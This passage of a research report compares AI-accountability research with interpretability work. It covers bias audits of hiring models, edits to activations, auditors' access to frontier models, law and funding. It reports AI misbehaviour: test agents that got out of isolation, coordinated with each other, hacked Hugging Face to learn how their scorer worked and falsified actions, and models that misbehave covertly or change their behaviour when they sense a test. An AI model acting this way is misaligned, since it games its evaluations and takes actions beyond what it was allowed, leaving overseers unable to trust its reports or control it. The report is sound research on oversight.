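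Both outside results could be correct, however. A model could be lenient towards someone it is told is Black and harsher towards someone who merely writes in a Black dialect. A defendant's lawyer would want to know both facts, and a single slope would not show the difference between them.

Cyberey and colleagues also checked whether the inside results corresponded to a real risk. When they gave the models inputs with strong implicit cues about gender, the outside scores rose towards the inside ones. An auditor without access to the internals could therefore have found the bias, but only by trying the right inputs. For an accountability researcher, the best use of an inside test may be to indicate when a clean result from a name-swap test deserves another look. The follow-up can then produce evidence about outcomes that a court or regulator would recognise.

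### Editing the model or instructing it

An employer who learns that a hiring model is biased can tell it not to discriminate, which is easier than editing its activations. Karvonen and Marks compared the two approaches. They tested four instructions, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles, and averaged the results. They kept the instructions in place when they edited the activations, so their comparison shows what the edit adds to prompting, not how the edit performs alone.

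The instructions were enough with simple prompts, but when Karvonen and Marks added a description of Meta from its careers page, Mistral's 11-point gap appeared despite the same instructions. The outcome also depended on the wording, and some combinations of model, employer and instruction produced gaps of up to 15 points. Three commercial models showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they could answer only yes or no about a candidate for Meta. These gaps disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, but returned when the prompt also limited them to accepting the top 10 per cent. An employer could not have predicted these changes from the simple test. The edit kept the gaps in the open-weight models small in every setting.

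Other tests of prompting also found it unreliable, although they did not compare it with an edit. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* reports that neither asking the model to explain its reasoning nor adding a statement encouraging diversity, equity and inclusion to a hiring prompt consistently reduced the gender gap. Asking for reasons also made the models up to 40 per cent less likely to hire a candidate, so an employer who did this could end up with a stricter model that was just as biased.

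*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the answers models give under such instructions with the answers they give when they have no information about race or gender, which is a useful benchmark. Telling models not to discriminate, to ignore the information, or to imagine not having it only partly reduced bias. It also made their answers less like the ones they gave without the information, often because the models became more likely to say yes to everyone.

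Withholding the information instead requires no access to internals, but it works less well for résumés than for a form with a box for race. When Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network, the models still favoured candidates from historically Black colleges. Editing the models' internals reduced that gap too.

The evidence for the edit also has gaps. Most of Karvonen and Marks's tests had no detailed job description, and they measured the edited models' general knowledge but not whether the models chose better-qualified people. The method is fragile too. When Karvonen and Marks deleted the race and gender directions instead of moving each activation to the midpoint, the Gemma 3 models could no longer give valid answers. They cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025), which cut racial bias by about half in two smaller models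 but worked poorly when the prompt format changed.

### Removing bias without erasing demographic information

A model sometimes needs to recognise a demographic group, such as when a patient's sex affects a diagnosis. Shan and Mueller (December 2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether they could remove stereotypes about occupations and leave this ability intact. They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight names or eight occupations and asked it to assign each one a race or gender. They counted recognising the likely group behind a name as a legitimate ability and linking an occupation to a group as a stereotype.

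Shan and Mueller measured stereotyping by how far the model's answers departed from an even split between groups, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ P(c) log [P(c) / R(c)]

P(c) is the share of answers that go to group c, and R(c) is that group's share under an even split. The score is zero for an even split, and would be about 0.45 if a model assigned "engineer" to four racial groups in the proportions 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent.

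They switched off up to 100 sparse-autoencoder features per layer, chosen by several criteria, including their estimated effect on the model's answer and their correlation with a demographic group. They also asked the model what level of education each occupation requires and compared its answers with US labour statistics.

| Features switched off | Stereotype being measured | Change in stereotyping | Change in accuracy on names |
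|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effect on race answers for names | Race and occupation | −34.2% | −2.1% |
| Largest effect on gender answers for names | Gender and occupation | −6.1% | +0.8% |
| Largest effect on education answers | Education and occupation | +75.5% | Not applicable |
| Strongest correlation with education level | Education and occupation | −30.7% | Not applicable |

The first two rows support the idea that a model can lose some of a stereotype and keep the related knowledge, although the reduction for gender is small. In the third row, however, the same method of choosing features that reduced racial stereotyping made the education answers much worse, because the model began to answer "bachelor's degree" regardless of what the occupation required. The edit for race reduced stereotyping overall, including for engineers and developers, but increased it for janitors and carpenters.

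Shan and Mueller did not compare their edits with prompting in these tests, and they did not directly measure hiring decisions. A model that associates "engineer" equally with four races could still reject more Black engineers. Still, when a vendor offers an edited model as a remedy, the results give regulators a reason to retest every protected group and a range of jobs, including jobs nobody had complained about.

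### Which audit questions gain from internals

Model internals add almost nothing when an auditor wants to know what a system did to people, such as whether an employer's tool selected fewer women last year. Asking for more records would be more useful. If the records are missing, building realistic test cases is more useful than examining activations, because the hiring experiments show that a poorly chosen prompt can hide a gap entirely.

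Access to model internals helps more when the auditor has to decide whether to trust the company's answers. The evidence comes from small classifiers and a developer who cheated in only one way, so the size of the benefit is uncertain for a commercial language model. The direction of the effect seems more certain, because an auditor can learn little from a final decision about which input produced it.

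Experiments conflict on whether access to internals helps auditors find hidden behaviour that nobody has described in advance. Human investigators did better with weights and training data, while an AI agent did better with well-designed black-box tools. An auditor with a limited budget should probably start with varied prompts, then use internals to examine whatever still looks suspicious. The same order makes sense for detecting lies, because probes that are almost perfect on familiar examples can fail on new ones.

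Access to model internals helps most clearly with repair. Karvonen and Marks's internal edit worked in settings where four different instructions had failed, and prompting is the main alternative for an employer who cannot retrain the model. A repair still needs an outside test, so accountability researchers and model-internals researchers would have to cooperate on it.

The division-of-labour hypothesis says that neither tradition's methods add much to the other's work. It holds up well for measuring a known gap in a known population, but poorly for remedies. Cyberey and colleagues' trial and credit results suggest that it can also fail for conclusions.

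All three studies that changed a model's internals to test or reduce bias used open-weight models. The developer of a commercial model would have to make such a repair, or let someone else make it, before a rejected applicant could benefit.

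## Who has been allowed to see inside commercial models

Only the developers' own staff are known to have full access to the internals of leading commercial models. Government institutes and contracted evaluators have received more access than the public, but nearly always through an interface that returns text. Accountability researchers usually have the same access as any customer. These restrictions only partly explain why the two traditions have remained separate, because accountability researchers also seldom study the internals of models that anyone can download.

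### The case against black-box audits

As far as the public knew by 2024, voluntary outside audits of leading proprietary models had relied mainly on inputs and outputs. At FAccT that year, Casper and colleagues argued that this "black-box" access was too little for a rigorous audit. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter, and tests based on such guesses have often missed jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers). Black-box access also prevents an auditor from examining the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a harmful request, for example, the refusal could come from the model or from a filter in front of it.

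Some of their objections apply directly to discrimination. A hiring model might pass a simple statistical test and still reason in a biased way. A developer who knows which cases are in the test could change the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying fault. Explanations of individual decisions are also often unreliable when they come only from varying the inputs. This matters in places such as the EU, where people harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation.

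Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to disclose what access they had, and wanted deeper access where the stakes call for more scrutiny, but they did not conclude that every audit needs the weights. They also described a compromise called "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any analysis on a model but cannot copy its weights, which would be enough for mechanistic interpretability. Their paper reviews methods and does not compare audits at different levels of access. Later experiments support the case for deeper access when repairing bias and catching falsified answers, but much less when measuring a known gap.

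### What each group has received

Developers' staff can study their models in ways that outsiders cannot. Anthropic's April 2026 system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, has a section on white-box analyses, including large-scale monitoring of activations across transcripts from reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes what such work can reveal. Anthropic's staff looked for signs that Claude Mythos Preview could tell a test from real use. These signs appeared in the model's written output in 0.8 per cent of cases and only in its activations in another 6.5 per cent, so an evaluator who had only the transcripts would have missed most of them.

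Contracted evaluators have mostly worked with special versions of a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records the most access that each of eight developers had given outsiders before a release. It relies largely on the companies' own documents and survey answers.

| Developer | Deepest access for outside testers | Longest period |
|---|---|---|
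| OpenAI | Model without safety training or filters | 2 to 3 weeks |
| xAI | Model without safety training or filters | More than 5 weeks |
| Z.ai | Model without safety training or filters | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Model with safety filters switched off | 3 to 5 weeks |
| Anthropic | Queries, with no storage of the testers' data | Not stated |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | No outside testing mentioned | Not applicable |

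A model without safety training answers any request, so testers can find out what it is capable of. None of the entries includes weights or activations. OpenAI's list of nine outside organisations covers subjects such as biological weapons, hacking, sabotage and deception. Microsoft's work on content safety and "psychosocial harms" is the closest of these to accountability research. Google DeepMind includes "societal risk" among the subjects tested but does not name its testers.

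According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), assessors given access to its models sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish. Its standard contract treats the outputs of an unreleased model as confidential. An assessor who found that such a model rejected Black applicants more often would therefore need OpenAI's written approval to publish the finding before the model's release. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and it says that payment never depends on the results.

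OpenAI has given several evaluators slightly deeper access by letting them read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that removing passages in which the model o3 speculated about being in a test raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. The experiment required more than ordinary black-box access, but not access to activations.

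Government institutes have had similar access, with some extra information about safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested several versions of the filters that OpenAI and Anthropic put around their models, and have seen details of how the filters work. Even so, much of AISI's published work examines how models behave. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four Claude models would sabotage safety research when placed in simulated AI laboratories.

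A government institute can also lose its access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic released the model in September 2026 without first submitting it to AISI, although similar US organisations received it. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* reports that in April the institute had published tests of the original Mythos model's hacking abilities. The UK government did not criticise Anthropic directly.

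Researchers without such arrangements have to use public products and documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for example, relies on documents alone. It compares the card with earlier ones and with those of OpenAI and Google to judge how much of the reporting someone else could verify. This is useful accountability work, but it depends on what the company chose to write down.

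### Two scales for describing access

In January 2026, two papers proposed ways to make such arrangements comparable. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock and colleagues rate access to the model, information about it, and time.

Access Level 1 (AL1) combines black-box access with basic information, such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). It includes the model's chain of thought and versions of the model without safety training. AL2 adds fine-tuning, the probabilities of possible next words, and more detail about the developer's own tests. AL3 adds activations, gradients and a detailed breakdown of the training data. Evaluators should have at least 20 business days at the first two levels and longer at the third.

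Real evaluations are often too short to meet AL1, which calls for twenty business days. OpenAI's longest period in the table is shorter than that, and Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI had already offered parts of AL2, fine-tuning and word probabilities, by 2023, and Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide the whole level now. They found no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box access on a closed model, and Apollo Research was still asking for that access four months later.

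The other paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, rates how much confidence an audit of a whole company can provide. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) depend on access to staff and records as well as models.

| Level | Access to models | Estimated cost | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box, with chain of thought | $300,000–$600,000 | Possible now |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
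| AAL-3 | White-box | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Full inspection, including hardware | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At AAL-2, they reproduce some of its tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. Only AAL-4 is meant to withstand a company determined to deceive them. The paper counts the non-profit evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. The cost estimates are rough, but even the lowest is more than many university research groups could afford.

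Neither scale was designed with discrimination in mind. Charnock and colleagues focus on dangerous capabilities. The four risks in *Frontier AI Auditing* are misuse, unintended behaviour, weak information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on AI. A biased hiring model might count as unintended behaviour, but the paper does not dwell on such cases. If companies adopted both proposals in full, safety evaluators would have much more access, but accountability researchers might have no more than they do now.

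### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not know about it until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, so nobody could have investigated it by buying a subscription.

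OpenAI let three outsiders examine its records: two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at the company's offices. They had agreed on seven questions with OpenAI:

- Which models took part, and were they meant for release?
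- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test they were taking contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI had asked for the last question, and the answer was largely yes. The agents were working on a set of hacking exercises, an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of which were impossible to solve in the intended way. Many agents looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them, which should have been isolated from one another, found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions the agents had falsified, though every case the investigators found was a small experiment.

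The quality of the evidence depended on repeated requests. On their first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts, and they received the full record of 1.2 million message-board entries only late on the last day. By the second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which turned out to cover roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. OpenAI then invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, which raised coverage to just over 90 per cent. A report written after the first visit would have relied on a small and possibly unrepresentative sample.

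Even then, the investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and could not query the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. They worked from transcripts, messages and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers, so they did not study model internals. There was so much text that they had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, about as much as *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates for an entire AAL-1 audit.

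OpenAI could redact any non-public information and removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues state that the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. The agreed scope limited their work more than the redactions did, and they did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the planned remedies would work.

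An accountability researcher would probably have started with those questions. With OpenAI's consent, the investigators could request information and discuss it, but they could not impose a sanction, which Kun's definition of accountability also requires. They produced a far more detailed public record than outsiders could have assembled alone, but the company under investigation still decided what they would investigate.

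### What the law presumes

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that governments have begun to require assurances that no outsider can check. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments, 17 of them adopted or strengthened in 13 jurisdictions since a 2019 baseline. For each instrument i they compared two levels of access:

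- Aᵢ, the access that the instrument implicitly assumes
- Vᵢ, the deepest access that independent evaluators routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025

If Vᵢ is at least as high as Aᵢ, an outsider can verify compliance and the instrument is coded green. If Vᵢ is lower, there is an "audit gap", which is coded amber if better access arrangements could close it and red if they could not with the tools now in wide use.

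Of the seven instruments discussed in detail, none is rated fully green. Singapore's testing framework comes closest, with a mixture of green and amber. The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models are amber, as are the instruments from South Korea, India, the Council of Europe and the OECD. California's SB-53 is red. An earlier California bill, SB-1047, would have required third-party safety assessments, but the governor vetoed it. SB-53 also addresses catastrophic risk but relies more on disclosure.

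The coding is open to dispute. Three of the seven instruments, those from Singapore, the Council of Europe and the OECD, are listed as needing only behavioural evidence, which evaluators can already collect, so the formula should make them fully green. Seth and Sankarapu seem to have judged what it would take to prove the properties each instrument covers, regardless of what evidence it accepts. They also rank documents and training data as a level between black-box and grey-box access, although an auditor can have either without the other. Their main finding is best read as a claim about what outsiders can verify. A company can comply fully with these laws and still leave outsiders unable to confirm that its model has no hidden objective.

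Seth and Sankarapu reach the opposite conclusion about discrimination. They list behavioural evidence as "sufficient" for claims about bias and evidence from internals as "not needed". If they are right, accountability researchers have lost little by lacking access to internals. Their view fits the experiments on measuring a known gap, but Cyberey and colleagues' trial and credit results suggest that it is too sweeping for claims that a model is unbiased in general. Proving that a model has no bias on any input is difficult for the same reason as proving that it has no hidden objective.

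### What European law allows

The EU has gone further than most jurisdictions in giving outsiders a way to access model internals. Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must have independent evaluators assess their most capable models for systemic risk, unless a model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, adequate access for these evaluators can include activations, gradients and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

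It is unclear how much this guarantees. Apollo Research reads the provision on activations as applying to a company's in-house evaluators, and wants the EU to clarify that outsiders should have equivalent access. Charnock and colleagues think AL1, which gives no access to model internals, could satisfy the code's "best practice" standard. On their reading, white-box access would be one of the "more innovative" methods a company may choose to offer.

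The code is also about systemic risks. Charnock and colleagues consider the main ones to be weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An academic with the right expertise could qualify as an evaluator, but suspecting that a model discriminates against job applicants would not by itself entitle anyone to examine its activations.

The European Commission has stronger powers under Article 92 of the AI Act. It can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that refuses. An accountability researcher could therefore see inside a commercial model against the developer's wishes, but only by working for the Commission.

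### Companies' objections and evaluators' replies

Companies have several reasons to refuse deeper access, and some are well founded. Researchers have worked out the size of a model's internal layers from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, so even access to those probabilities can reveal trade secrets. An evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. There are also security risks. A version of the model without safety training could help someone plan a cyberattack, and a leaked list of ways around its filters would be useful to criminals.

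Privacy law can prevent a company from sharing personal information in its training data, and export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time, often in the busy weeks before a release. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, charts the risks of different kinds of access in an "Access–Risk Matrix" and suggests ways to reduce them.

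Evaluators reply that these reasons justify controlling access but seldom justify denying it. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let an auditor run approved analyses there. Businesses already show confidential records to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. The outside investigators at OpenAI read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts on the premises, which suggests that companies can relax secrecy when they have a strong reason to cooperate. Anthropic has offered more limited scrutiny of its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, promising to let some external reviewers read the redacted passages and comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

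Apollo Research also proposes that if a company's staff used a model's activations or edited its internals to test its safety, outside evaluators should be able to do the equivalent unless the company can show that they don't need to. Apollo carries out such evaluations and would benefit from this rule, but the argument is sound because outsiders cannot check a result that depends on stronger tools than they have.

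Companies have also argued that deeper access is unnecessary. While lobbying the EU over a draft of the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is true for some purposes, as Google's example of checking performance suggests, but that does not mean outside tests are better for finding out why a system fails or whether a repair will last.

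Evaluators also have confidentiality concerns. A company that stores an evaluator's test questions could train its next model on them, which would make the test worthless. Several developers therefore promise not to keep the inputs and outputs. An accountability researcher who tests a model with paired résumés would need the same protection.

### Open-weight models as a test of the explanation

If restricted access were the main reason the two traditions rarely work together, they should collaborate wherever model weights are public. The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones, and researchers can examine every activation in them without permission.

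Studies that combine accountability and model-internals research cluster on models whose internals researchers can access, as the experiments on editing out bias show. The hiring study tested Claude only from outside, even though an Anthropic employee was a co-author. We would expect this if access determines which models such studies can use.

But such studies are rare, as Silva and Oduro's counts show. Casper and colleagues observe that most academic work on evaluating AI systems, in which they include studies of fairness and discrimination, has historically used models with open weights and data. Many accountability researchers must therefore have had the weights available and tested only the outputs. Researchers have had the opportunity to look inside since at least 2020, when Vig and colleagues were already tracing gender bias inside language models.

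Developers' staff have had full access all along, so we would expect them to have done more work combining accountability and model internals than outsiders have. But the white-box results that Apollo Research cites from Anthropic concern whether models can tell that they are being tested, not discrimination. This is harder to interpret than outsiders' record because companies may have done fairness work on internals without publishing it, perhaps because the results could be used against them in court. Still, the published examples suggest that people with access use it for the questions they already had.

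Cost does not explain the shortage either, at least for small models. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, stored at two bytes per parameter, take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card. Cyberey and colleagues used models of about this size. The largest open-weight models need a cluster of expensive processors, so a university group may be legally allowed to examine their internals but have no practical way to do so.

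A better explanation is that accountability researchers often cannot answer their questions from model weights. Someone who wants to know whether a particular employer's tool rejected more women needs that tool's decisions. Another developer's open-weight model may have learned from different data, so finding a direction that represents race in one model is little evidence of whether another uses race in the same way.

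Even an auditor with the right weights would miss much of the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "configuration drift" for changes in a system's behaviour while the model stays the same. A company can rewrite the system prompt, adjust a filter, connect a new source of information, or send some users to a different model. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, details about the employer brought out a racial gap that a simple prompt had mostly hidden, so an auditor who didn't know the employer's prompt could have missed it.

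If a vendor builds its product on an open-weight model, an auditor could examine the same weights that screen the applicants, rather than a substitute, without the original developer's cooperation. The vendor would still have to disclose which model it uses, whether it has fine-tuned it, what the prompt contains, and how it turns scores into rejections. An auditor could understand most of this information without training in interpretability, and for many discrimination cases it would be more useful than access to another company's closed model.

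## What funders' calls and grants pay for

A team that wants to study racial bias inside an open-weight hiring model can do so without the developer's permission, but it needs money. Philanthropists who fund AI safety have different goals from those who fund work on AI's social effects, and neither group has made such a study a priority. Both have still published calls under which the team could have applied if it described the project in the funder's terms.

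### Open Philanthropy's call for safety research

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, which closed to most applicants in April 2025, invited technical research on the risk that AI systems will pursue goals nobody gave them and harm people as a result. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million over five months, mostly in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants started with a 300-word expression of interest and did not need a record in safety research.

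Open Philanthropy's call covered 21 research areas, seven of them under the heading "model transparency". One of the funder's eight favourite areas was the practical use of white-box methods. In its guide for applicants, the funder asked for projects comparing these methods with the best black-box alternatives. It cited an attempt by Durmus and colleagues to reduce bias by steering a model's internal features, which worked no better than prompting. It invited researchers to look for situations where prompting fails and steering might succeed.

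Karvonen and Marks's hiring study closely matches that invitation, because their edit worked where instructions not to discriminate had failed. Open Philanthropy supported the study, though perhaps not through this call.

Other areas would have suited such a project less well. For work on jailbreaks and unintended misbehaviour, Open Philanthropy wanted cases in which a model competently pursues a goal its developers tried to forbid. It excluded mistakes, which it expected developers to fix as models became more capable. A hiring model's unequal scores for equally qualified people would probably count as mistakes. Open Philanthropy also warned that it might ask applicants to connect their proposals to its concerns about misaligned AI.

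### Schmidt Sciences and deceptive models

Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Wendy Schmidt and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, has an *AI Interpretability* programme to help people detect when a model gives them untrustworthy information. Schmidt Sciences plans a competition in which "blue teams" use interpretability tools to find deceptive behaviour without knowing in advance what to look for.

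In its 2026 call for interpretability proposals, Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million each for projects lasting one to three years. It wanted methods that detect deceptive behaviour or steer a model away from it, and that outperform methods without access to the weights. It defined deceptive behaviour as a contradiction between a model's statements or actions and what it internally represents as true or as the best action. Applicants could not propose "general-purpose auditing techniques for AI" unless they also assessed the effect on deception.

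A study of discrimination could meet this condition if it examined the reasons a model gives for its decisions. Researchers could look in an open-weight model for the kind of undisclosed bias that Karvonen and Marks found in Claude 4 Sonnet, and test whether its activations reveal it. They would have to show that the model represents its real reason internally, which is harder than showing that race affects the decision. A project that only reduced the gap in interview rates would not qualify.

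Schmidt Sciences ran a companion call, Science of Trustworthy AI, with grants of up to $1 million in one tier and from $1 million to $5 million or more in the other. Its research agenda covers misalignment, better measurements and interventions, and oversight of AI systems with superhuman abilities. Schmidt Sciences preferred collaborations between several laboratories and warned against evaluations without a credible argument for their validity. Accountability researchers who specialise in measurement could contribute, but applicants would still have to promise a meaningful reduction in the risks from frontier AI.

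### Humanity AI's first grants and open call

Ten US foundations launched Humanity AI in October 2025 to give people more say in the future of AI. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the ten, announced a total of $500 million over five years for five priorities: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The security priority includes holding companies to high standards when they automate decisions about credit and lending.

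The $500 million is not a single fund. Each foundation makes its own grants, and Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages an additional pooled fund. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* gives the first awards from that pool, made in May 2026. Ten organisations received $500,000 each:

- AI Now Institute, for policy research on accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government
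- Center for Democracy and Technology, for advocacy on civil rights and liberties
- Center on Resilience & Digital Justice, for accountability and repair after digital and AI harms
- Council on Foreign Relations, for policy analysis and public discussion
- Distributed AI Research (DAIR) Institute, for community-driven research
- Kinfolk Tech, for work on memory through art and technology
- Partnership on AI, for collaboration between companies, academics, media and civil society
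- Pulitzer Center, for journalism about AI
- Student Defense, for guidance to colleges that adopt AI
- TechEquity, for holding the technology industry to account

Another $3 million went to AI Civics, which is led by the research institute Data & Society and will bring people together in libraries to discuss AI. None of the grant descriptions mentions model internals, but they are only a line or two long, and these organisations also do other work.

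On 10 September, Humanity AI (2026) announced an open call for the remaining $10 million, with a deadline of 21 October. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) covered three of the five priorities: education, labour and the economy, and the arts and humanities. Applicants could ask for between $75,000 and $1 million. Its examples of eligible technical work included audits, datasets, and evaluations that focus on overlooked communities. For projects that relied on AI models, the funder gave priority to open-weight or open-source models.

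Under these rules, a US workers' organisation could have proposed an audit of a hiring model and paid an interpretability researcher to do part of it. But the workers would have had to set the project's goals and shape its approach, and the funder excluded work that was primarily research and did not advance community leadership and action. An interpretability laboratory that planned the whole study before looking for a community partner would have had a weak application.

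| | Open Philanthropy, technical safety | Schmidt Sciences, interpretability | Humanity AI, open call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | About $40 million | Not stated | $10 million |
| Typical grant | $50,000–$5 million | $300,000–$1 million | $75,000–$1 million |
| Deadline | April 2025 | May 2026 | October 2026 |
| What a study of bias inside a hiring model would need | A white-box method that might outperform prompting | A test for deceptive behaviour | Leadership by the people affected, and a plan for action |

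### Governments and AI companies as funders

Governments and companies also fund safety research together. The UK's AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The total has since reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences, the public funder UK Research and Innovation, and the AI safety institutes of Canada and Australia.

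The AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023, has more than $10 million for safety research and independent evaluations of frontier models. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists among the fund's backers. One philanthropic backer, the Packard Foundation, also helped to found Humanity AI, so at least one foundation pays for both kinds of work.

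Money connected to AI companies also reaches community groups. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 US nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each. The round was almost three times the $18 million that Humanity AI had committed from its pooled fund by then. Its priorities were community services, the arts and local journalism, and did not include auditing or interpretability.

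### A proposal that falls between funders

Brad LeClerc argues in *Closing the Gap* (2026) that separate funding keeps safety and ethics research apart. LeClerc's main example is a researcher who wants to use mechanistic interpretability to study how language models encode racial bias. A safety funder sees a justice project that fits none of its research areas. A programme officer at a progressive foundation wants to know what the project will do for communities and cannot evaluate a proposal about activation vectors. Neither objects to the work in principle, but their forms have no place for it and their reviewers lack the right background. The researcher therefore has to get a safety grant and include the fairness question without drawing attention to it, or get an ethics grant and play down the technical methods.

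LeClerc also thinks funders reward each side for criticising the other. An ethics researcher who calls extinction risk a distraction gives progressive foundations a reason to pay for work on present harms. Dismissing ethics research as vague makes a safety researcher more appealing to a funder that values technical rigour. LeClerc accepts that most of these researchers believe what they say and that some of the separation reflects real intellectual differences. The argument about incentives is plausible, but LeClerc identifies no grant won or lost because of such criticism.

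The calls support part of the argument about reviewers. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its 21 areas were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". It was willing to fund some projects in other areas but gave these 21 priority. If the evaluators knew little about discrimination, the list would tend to omit it even if nobody at the funder considered it unimportant.

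Open Philanthropy's guide used bias reduction as an example in one of its favourite areas, so LeClerc goes too far in suggesting that the proposal matches neither funder's categories. The hiring study also had an Open Philanthropy grant, and Karvonen and Marks hardly had to hide its test of fairness, which was in the title. But they presented the study as a test of an interpretability method, which is what the funder had asked for. A proposal to document how employers use biased models, with interpretability as one of several tools, would have been harder to fit into the call.

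LeClerc was also writing before Humanity AI published its open call in September. LeClerc objected that none of the coalition's five priorities mentioned evaluation methods or technical tools, and warned that the money could end up paying only for analysis of outputs. LeClerc urged the coalition to make room for technical work before it settled its grant categories. The coalition did so to some extent, as the call included evaluations, audits and technical infrastructure but did not mention interpretability.

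Humanity AI's $500 million covers five years, so it averages $100 million a year. LeClerc expected Open Philanthropy to spend over $130 million on AI safety in 2025 alone, but describes Humanity AI's five-year total as about four times Open Philanthropy's annual spending. The contrast between technology wealth and progressive philanthropy is also too simple, because the Omidyar, Packard and Kapor fortunes behind three of Humanity AI's founders came from technology companies.

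### Two awards from a safety funder

Schmidt Sciences has paid for work that includes social questions. Apollo Research compiled *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* on Schmidt Sciences' behalf, with contributors from AI companies, universities and nonprofits. The review's section on sociotechnical problems covers the field's social and philosophical difficulties and how governments might use technical progress. The review cites Ananny and Crawford's critique of transparency.

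The review is evidence that a funder of interpretability was willing to pay for discussion of governance. But most of it covers technical methods and their applications, and it is not a joint study of discrimination. The 2026 interpretability call was much narrower, excluding studies of broader social effects that do not analyse a model's reasoning.

A second award comes closer to accountability research. Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reports a $300,000 grant to Aylin Caliskan for research on whether language models show motivated reasoning, the human habit of reasoning towards a preferred conclusion. The project aims to make models' reasoning fairer, more accurate, more transparent and more consistent with safety objectives. The announcement does not specify the methods, and Caliskan could pursue these aims with or without examining activations.

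Safety funders made both awards. A comparable award from the accountability side would be a Humanity AI grant for an audit that examines a model's internals. The awards from the open call will be better evidence of the coalition's willingness to fund such an audit than the call's wording is.

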